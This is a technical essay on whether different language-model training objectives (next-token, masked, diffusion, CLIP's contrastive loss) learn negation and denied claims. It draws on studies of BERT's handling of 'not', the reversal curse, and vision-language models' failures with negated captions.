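Suppose a training text reads "The bridge is unsafe. The ministry has since denied this." Let c stand for the words of the claim and d for the words of the denial. Left-to-right training raises

log p(c, d) = log p(c) + log p(d | c)

When a denial d follows a claim c, the log-probability of the text is log p(c) + log p(d | c). The first term is the same as it would be without the denial, so the model is trained to predict the claim as much as it would be by a plain assertion. The second term only trains it to expect a denial after such a claim. If the denial comes first, the sum is log p(d) + log p(c | d), and the model at least predicts the claim in a context that includes the denial.

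Later words still have some influence on how a model represents earlier ones. To predict the denial, the model has to use its vectors for the claim, so the second term also adjusts the layers that compute those vectors. The closest measured case is *Beyond URLs*, which placed labels, none of which denied anything, either before or after each page of pretraining text. Labels at the end gave the model something extra to predict. With detailed topic labels at the end, the model needed about 20% fewer tokens to match ordinary pretraining. With web addresses at the end, probes could read a page's quality and author more accurately than in a model trained without labels.

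A masked model has no causal mask. It is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so it could use the ministry's denial when it fills in "The bridge is ___". But the correct word is still "unsafe", so it too is trained to predict the denied claim.

### What masked models did with "not"

BERT, from 2018, is the best-known masked model. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted words like "not" into fill-in-the-blank sentences and counted how often a model's first choice stayed the same. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". They also tested Transformer-XL, which predicts from left to right, and ELMo, which combines two networks of an older type that read in opposite directions.

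| Type of question | Transformer-XL | ELMo (larger version) | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one facts, such as capitals | 88.7% | 56.5% | 22.7% |
| Facts where many things share an answer | 46.6% | 89.4% | 45.0% |
| Many-to-many facts | 44.2% | 80.5% | 54.2% |
| Everyday knowledge | 32.0% | 53.5% | 31.3% |
| Reading-test questions | 46.9% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

Apart from the first row, BERT did about as well as the left-to-right model. That makes sense, because in "Birds cannot ___" the negation comes before the blank, where both models can use it. The models differ in size and training text, so the table isn't a controlled comparison. Its figures also aren't error rates, because they include facts the models never knew, and a wrong answer can become right after "not".

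In another experiment, they kept the architecture fixed and trained a BERT model from scratch on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences about 200 subjects. The adjectives came in opposite pairs, and subjects in the same group shared properties, so the model could in principle have inferred "x is not bad" from "x is good". It got about 90% of the training sentences right but only 20% of the new ones. Since half the training sentences were negated, rarity can't be the whole explanation for poor negation. After the researchers finetuned BERT to label sentences as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly.

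The change of objective evidently helped, but by less than the comparison suggests. Choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among 20 adjectives, and the finetuning data included false sentences marked as false, which the original training text never did.

Later work found large differences among masked models. In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024), BERT-base failed to take "not" into account, while RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with nearly the same design and much more training text, did so to some extent. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) improved such models with further training on pairs of sentences. But some of the largest gains were on WiC and WSC, where no negation affects the correct answer, so better understanding of negation can't explain those gains.

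A negation test on models that differ only in their training objective would be fairer and more informative than the comparison of BERT with Transformer-XL. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compared such models on a large scale and found left-to-right training more data-efficient than masked training. Training first from left to right and then with masks worked better than training with masks alone.

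### The reversal curse

The reversal curse is the best-studied effect of word order on what a model stores. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues used invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" to show that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the prompt gave the description, the right name was no more likely than a random one. Going from the bridge back to an earlier denial is a similar backward step.

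*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) compared training objectives on a simple task. The models learned key-value pairs, then had to give the value for a key (forward) or the key for a value (backward).

| Training | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 100% | 0% |
| The same, on normal and reversed text | 100% | 0% |
| Predict hidden tokens, with a fixed share hidden | 21% | 22% |
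| Predict hidden tokens, with a random share hidden | 100% | 100% |

The main experiments used a different architecture for some of the objectives, but the researchers report consistent results when all the objectives shared the same architecture, so the objective seems to explain the differences. The third row also shows that context on both sides isn't enough. If the mask rarely hides a whole key, the model gets little practice at recalling one from its value alone. Reversing the text token by token didn't help because it scrambled the keys. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had more success by reversing text while keeping names intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024).

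On real Wikipedia text, the advantage was much smaller. A small model trained with a random share of the text hidden answered 7.9% of backward questions, compared with 4.3% for a left-to-right model of the same size. The left-to-right model did better on forward questions (14% compared with 11%).

### Diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models also learn from text with a random share of it hidden. To write, they start with every position blank and fill in the text over several steps, in any order.

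*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compares two diffusion models with three left-to-right models, all finetuned on facts stated in one direction. On one dataset, the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream correctly answered 81.5% and 35.0% of the questions that asked for the facts in reverse. The left-to-right models, including the recent Qwen3.5-4B, answered between 0 and 2.8%. Dream began as a left-to-right model, which may be why it did worse than LLaDA.

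These models differ in many ways besides their objective. Pan, Hahami and colleagues isolated the objective better in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (2025) by giving an ordinary Llama model a similar task. They gave the model a prompt containing a copy of each document with some words hidden, and trained it to write out the original. Llama kept its causal mask and still predicted the next word, but the copy let it use words from later in the document.

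| Model and finetuning | Invented names and descriptions | Invented biographies | Recent events from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 0% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Llama 8B, ordinary, with paraphrases in the same order | 0.4% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 8B, restoring hidden words | 94.9% | 59.8% | 93.0% |
| LLaDA 8B, diffusion | 91.3% | 69.6% | 77.8% |

The table gives scores on backward questions, measured as the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. The first column covers facts that stated the name first. These results are the clearest evidence that a model with a left-to-right architecture can overcome much of the reversal curse when trained on a suitable task.

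Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that the task has to make the model predict the name from the description. When they never hid the name, backward accuracy fell to 0% on all three collections they tested this way. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. Their internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and the researchers found no consistent step from one to the other using a linear probe.

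### What the curse suggests about denials

Jeon and colleagues explain the difference with a one-layer model. The score of a word A at a blank is

score(A) = Σ α_k Y(A, x_k)

Here x_k is a visible word, α_k is the attention it gets, which is always positive, and Y(A, x_k) measures how strongly that word supports A. Left-to-right training on "A is B" raises Y(B, A) but leaves Y(A, B) unchanged, because B isn't in the context when the model predicts A. Masked training can raise Y(A, B) by hiding A and having the model predict it with B visible. The reversed question, which gives B and asks for A, also uses Y(A, B), because a word's position affects only its attention.

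This last step depends on the architecture. With the same masked objective and sequences of 10 tokens, backward accuracy was 11.5% when the model added a learned position vector to each word. Adding this vector makes a word's support depend on its position. Two methods that use position only to compute attention reached 43.1% and 99.8%.

Left-to-right prediction isn't the whole cause of the reversal curse either. Wang and Sun (2025) found in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that ordinary left-to-right transformers can learn to reverse facts if each entity has its own single vector instead of a name made of several tokens. The models scored 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means that the right answer always ranked first. Wang and Sun suspect that ordinary models represent an entity differently when they read its name than when they predict it, and that learning about one name disturbs what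 they know about similar ones.

None of this shows that diffusion models would learn denials better. Hiding random words would train a model both to recall the denial from the claim and to predict the claim from the denial, whichever came first, but it would also strengthen the claim. In the one-layer formula, if "bridge" supports "unsafe", it does so whether or not "denied" is in the sentence. "Denied" can draw attention away from "bridge" or lower the score of "unsafe" by itself, but it can't make "bridge" count against "unsafe". Deeper models can combine the two words, but the association that helps with reversal here ignores the operator.

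Diffusion models may even learn more from each denied claim, because they learn more from each document. Without paraphrases, LLaDA scored 87.3% on forward questions in Pan and colleagues' first collection, and Llama scored 37.4%. These studies trained on assertions, so they don't show whether the same is true of denials. A controlled test would train one Llama model on denials by ordinary next-word prediction and another by restoring hidden words, then train matching copies on assertions.

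### Matching images with captions

CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, learned from pairs of images and captions. One network turns an image into a vector and another does the same for text. The objective is to make each image's vector more similar to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. If s_jk is the similarity between image j and caption k, the loss for image j is

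L_j = −log [exp(s_jj) / Σ_k exp(s_jk)]

and a matching term does the same for each caption. CLIP can usually match "a beach with no people" to its photo by the word "beach", since the other captions describe dogs or kitchens. "No" matters only if the batch also contains a crowded beach. Captions rarely say what is missing anyway. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a count that found negation in at most 0.7% of them. A left-to-right model at least has to predict the word "no" when it occurs, but CLIP's loss has no term for individual words.

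*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on about 79,000 examples. In one task, a model chose among four captions that stated which objects were or weren't in an image. Most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. On one set of photos, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption stated only which objects were present, and 3% of the time when it stated only which objects were absent.

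A score of 3% is far below chance, so CLIP wasn't just guessing. The wrong options included false captions about visible objects, such as "This image does not include a cat" for a photo of a cat. A model that ignores "not" will score that caption higher than a true one, such as "This image does not include a dog". Larger versions of CLIP did no better. CLIP's vectors for captions with and without "not" overlapped, while those from a text-only transformer trained for another purpose were separate. This suggests that transformers as such aren't the cause. However, *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, 2024) located parts of CLIP's text network that process negation, so the network doesn't ignore it entirely.

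Alhamoud and colleagues then finetuned CLIP and NegCLIP, a version trained to be more sensitive to word order, without changing the architecture. These are their scores on the four-caption task with everyday photos:

| Finetuning | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary captions | 34.7% | 28.9% |
| Captions with negation, same objective | 47.3% | 40.4% |
| As above, plus practice at choosing among four similar captions | 54.4% | 56.2% |

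Better data helped even with the old objective. The last row adds a new objective and captions that differ mainly in what they affirm or deny, so ignoring "not" leads to a higher training loss. Some of the gain in that row may just come from practice with the test's format. CLIP was also worse at finding images from ordinary captions after the fourth kind of finetuning (54.2%) than after the third (58.5%).

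Later repairs differ in what they change. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that a shortage of negated captions is only part of the problem and changes how the model compares images with texts. *Not Just What's There* leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a separate module for negation. That module also has to learn about negation from training data, so its success wouldn't show that the original architecture was at fault.
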